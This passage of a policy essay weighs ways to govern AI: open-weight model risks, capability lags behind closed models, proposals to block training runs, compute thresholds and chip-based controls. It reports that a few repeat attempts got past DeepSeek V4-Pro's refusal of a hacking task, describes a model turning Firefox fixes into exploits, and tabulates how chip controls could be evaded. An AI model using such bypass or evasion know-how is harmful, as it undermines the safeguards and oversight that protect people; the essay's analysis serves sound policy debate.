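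The refusals may be weak to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

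Defenders of open weights reply that a model's abilities matter less than its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, other models or their own skill. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found that most studies of misuse hadn't made the comparison. The test is fair for a single release, but it can be used to justify every release in a series, because each new model adds little to the one before. Moonshot argued this way when it pointed out that a rival open model could already hack better than Kimi.

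Recent evidence suggests that the marginal risk in hacking is no longer small. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a fix before most users have received it. Skilled people could write such attacks by hand, so the marginal risk comes from the time and money the model saves them and from attacks by people who lacked the skill.

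Open models can also be cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The simulated network had no defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

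### What a few months' lead is worth

If the best open models trail the best closed ones, restricting the closed ones gives defenders some time to prepare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the models on hacking alone.

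| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

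These figures depend on the date as well as the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against comparing models from different periods on a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case open models would be further behind the best that exists.

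If defenders repair half of the remaining known flaws every two months, about 35% would still be open to attack after three months and 12.5% after six. A six-month lead would therefore leave attackers about a third as many targets as a three-month lead, which is why Project Glasswing gives defenders early access. A lead is less useful against attacks like those on Firefox, because every new fix reveals a new flaw. It may help very little in biology, where a few months is rarely long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

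These lags also limit what a national ban could achieve. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing their strongest weights, attackers could still download Kimi, which is ahead of any American open model on Raschka's measure. The ban would barely hinder attackers, but it would deprive American organisations that avoid Chinese models of Ergo. It could delay attackers for longer if China joined it or if American companies took the lead in open models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

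### Blocking a training run

A rule about published weights doesn't cover how a company uses a model internally, where it may already be helping to build the next one. This worries Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Wheatley (2026) reported on that proposal in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*.

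*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development generally. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the government could block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor.

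This is weaker than pre-approval because a training run could go ahead unless the government objected. The waiting period is also narrow, since a company could still sell the new model to customers during those weeks. The public would therefore lose little immediately, but it would lose something later if the wait delayed a next model that was worth having sooner.

An earlier draft from Anthropic suggests the company expected the government to use its power to block models only rarely. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft, which Politico obtained, would block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. A limit that high would avoid blocking most harmless models,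 but someone would have to forecast the damage from a model that might not exist yet.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many firms that build small custom models can't. A hypothetical $10 million audit would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but make a $1 million model eleven times as expensive.

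The objection is much weaker if the law exempts small models, which Amodei's focus on the frontier would allow. Safety advocates reply that small downloadable models can be dangerous too, so an exemption would carry some risk. Amodei's company would benefit if rules discouraged new rivals, which is a reason to check the details of the plan but doesn't show that the risks are invented.

Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a trial 14-day wait before each model that advances the frontier can help with research on more capable models. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei, its CEO, still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build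 powerful AI first.

OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. These reviews cover internal use, which a rule about releases would miss, and the reviewers can examine the finished model rather than predict what a training run will produce. But OpenAI can change its own rules, and it loses money when its reviewers reject a model. Its founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next limit.

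### Why computing power is a poor guide to danger

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so most proposals decide which training runs to regulate by counting operations, the additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. A common estimate for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A Swiss public consortium trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens and published it in full. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and far below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

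A company can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, and outsiders can check the estimate against the number of chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days if each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. Few organisations have that many chips, so a regulator would have only a few projects to examine.

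But the number of operations used to train a model doesn't directly measure its danger, which comes from what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would therefore have missed some of the most capable models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this threshold had also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

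Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. If that is right, it is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A lower threshold also covers more models that are harmless, and it won't stay adequate for long. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

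The disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that a proposed agreement called Plan A depends on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If strong models need less computation than expected, a secret project could use a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Commenter Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest and most dangerous ones may still have needed more than 10²⁶. Both views can be right for now, since monitoring might catch the largest projects but miss models that were at the frontier a year earlier.

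A regulator could measure ability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considers this an excellent research tool but a flawed limit. It doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve problems and write code, so companies could stay within the limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their computing power. A regulator would need access to a company's internal records to check these measurements.

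### Controls built into chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than software because few factories can make them. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers evade the rule. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were gathered together and each was as fast as an H100, they would be enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

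Researchers have therefore proposed chips that help enforce the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper from the research organisation RAND, describes limits on which chips can work together and licences that a chip needs to run. Others have worked on verifying a chip's location.

| Control | What the chip does | Harmless work it could block | How people could get round it |
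|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Proves that it is near a trusted server | Work on chips with slow connections | Rent chips in a permitted country over the internet |
| Cluster limit | Exchanges data quickly only with an approved group of chips | Very large scientific simulations | Train on several groups that communicate less often |
| Licensed use | Stops or slows down without a valid licence | Work by anyone who can't get a licence | Break into the chip or steal the signing key |

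A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, where the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy.

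Controls on chips are the closest to everyday use. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block exports of powerful chips to China, much as it can review arms sales.

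Controls that depend on the work a chip is doing are much harder to build. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor would act as an execution monitor, checking each job against rules that could be updated later. Nvidia's recent chips already have some of the necessary parts, such as a way to prove which built-in software they are running. But the owner of a smuggled chip has plenty of time to take it apart. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

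Nvidia has also tried to make chips that run everything except one kind of program, which Doctorow said nobody knew how to do. In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards intended for games, so Nvidia released a card that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit. In 2022 a mining company released a program that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. Games ran normally throughout, so the restriction had little effect on ordinary users, but miners with money at stake got around it.

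AI training would be harder to recognise than mining, because it consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, as many scientific programs do. A cluster limit avoids the need to identify the program, but it restricts a weather model as much as a language model. Developers could also partly evade it by spreading training across smaller clusters. In 2023 Google DeepMind used its DiLoCo method to train a small language model on eight groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, with about the same results.

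The other main objection is that someone could misuse the controls. If chips stop working without a licence, whoever issues the licences has power over every hospital and company that depends on those chips, and a thief who stole the signing key would have the same power. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building any kill switch into chips, citing the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to listen in. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and hardly anyone bought it. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors, so compulsory controls might also drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. A location check carries much less risk of misuse than a licence, as long as the chip only reports where it is and nobody can use the report to switch it off.

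### Preparing for harm instead of preventing access

If some systems get past approval requirements, societies could put more effort into withstanding misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want institutions to reform.

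*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains the reasoning. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so the email filter or the bank is a better place to stop the theft. These defences work against every model, including open ones, and don't restrict harmless uses. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because a failure or theft at one of them would affect everyone. In the Firefox example, a resilient response would be to update users' browsers sooner after a fix is published, which would help whichever model the attacker used.

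One difficulty is that defenders are organisations, which Kapoor and colleagues themselves say change slowly. Most Australian government entities, for example, were still below Maturity Level 2 of the Essential Eight in 2025. A criminal can use a new open model without waiting for anyone's approval. Defence is also harder in some fields than others. A company can update a browser overnight, but no one can immunise a population that quickly.

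People who expect AI to far exceed human ability have a deeper objection. In the memo that VandeHei and Allen quote, Altman and Brockman warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its makers align it perfectly. Email filters and faster updates wouldn't help much against that. How much to rely on resilience therefore depends partly on how capable AI will become, and people disagree about that. The two approaches can also support each other. AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare.

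### Where the comparison with computers fails

Pre-approval has similar drawbacks for AI models and PCs, mainly because both are useful for tasks their makers never planned. But requiring approval for large training runs would involve far fewer cases than requiring it for programs. Microsoft's survey of Windows computers found 36.9 million different files, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs tens of thousands of chips, which limits how many can take place. Inspectors could therefore spend months on each run. The amateurs in Zittrain's history of the PC couldn't afford such a run even without an approval requirement. They can afford to adapt an open-weight model, but requiring approval to publish weights would take that option away.

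Doctorow's answer to bad gatekeepers, letting owners set the rules for their own machines, also works less well for AI. People who install a malicious program often suffer the damage themselves, but someone who uses a model to attack a hospital or make a pathogen harms strangers who had no say in the owner's rules. Computer worms harmed strangers too, but the worst harm people fear from AI is much larger. The average harm is a poor guide when one case could outweigh all the others.

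The sharpest difference is in what people can undo. Google can remove a malicious app from its store and disable it on many phones, while a published model stays available for good. Suppose a new model is worth 10 units a month to its users and has a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophe that costs 10,000. Three months of testing would reveal the danger. Testing before release costs 30 units of lost use. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the expected damage is 200, so it should test first. If it keeps the weights and could withdraw the model after a tenth of the damage, the expected damage is only 20, and it should release the model straight away. (All the figures are invented.)

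The result changes if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, because testing would then prevent only the damage done before that model's release. The result also depends on the 2% figure, which nobody knows how to estimate well for a frontier model. For a small model that recognises diseased cassava leaves, the chance of a catastrophe is so close to zero that three months of testing would do farmers far more harm than it could prevent.
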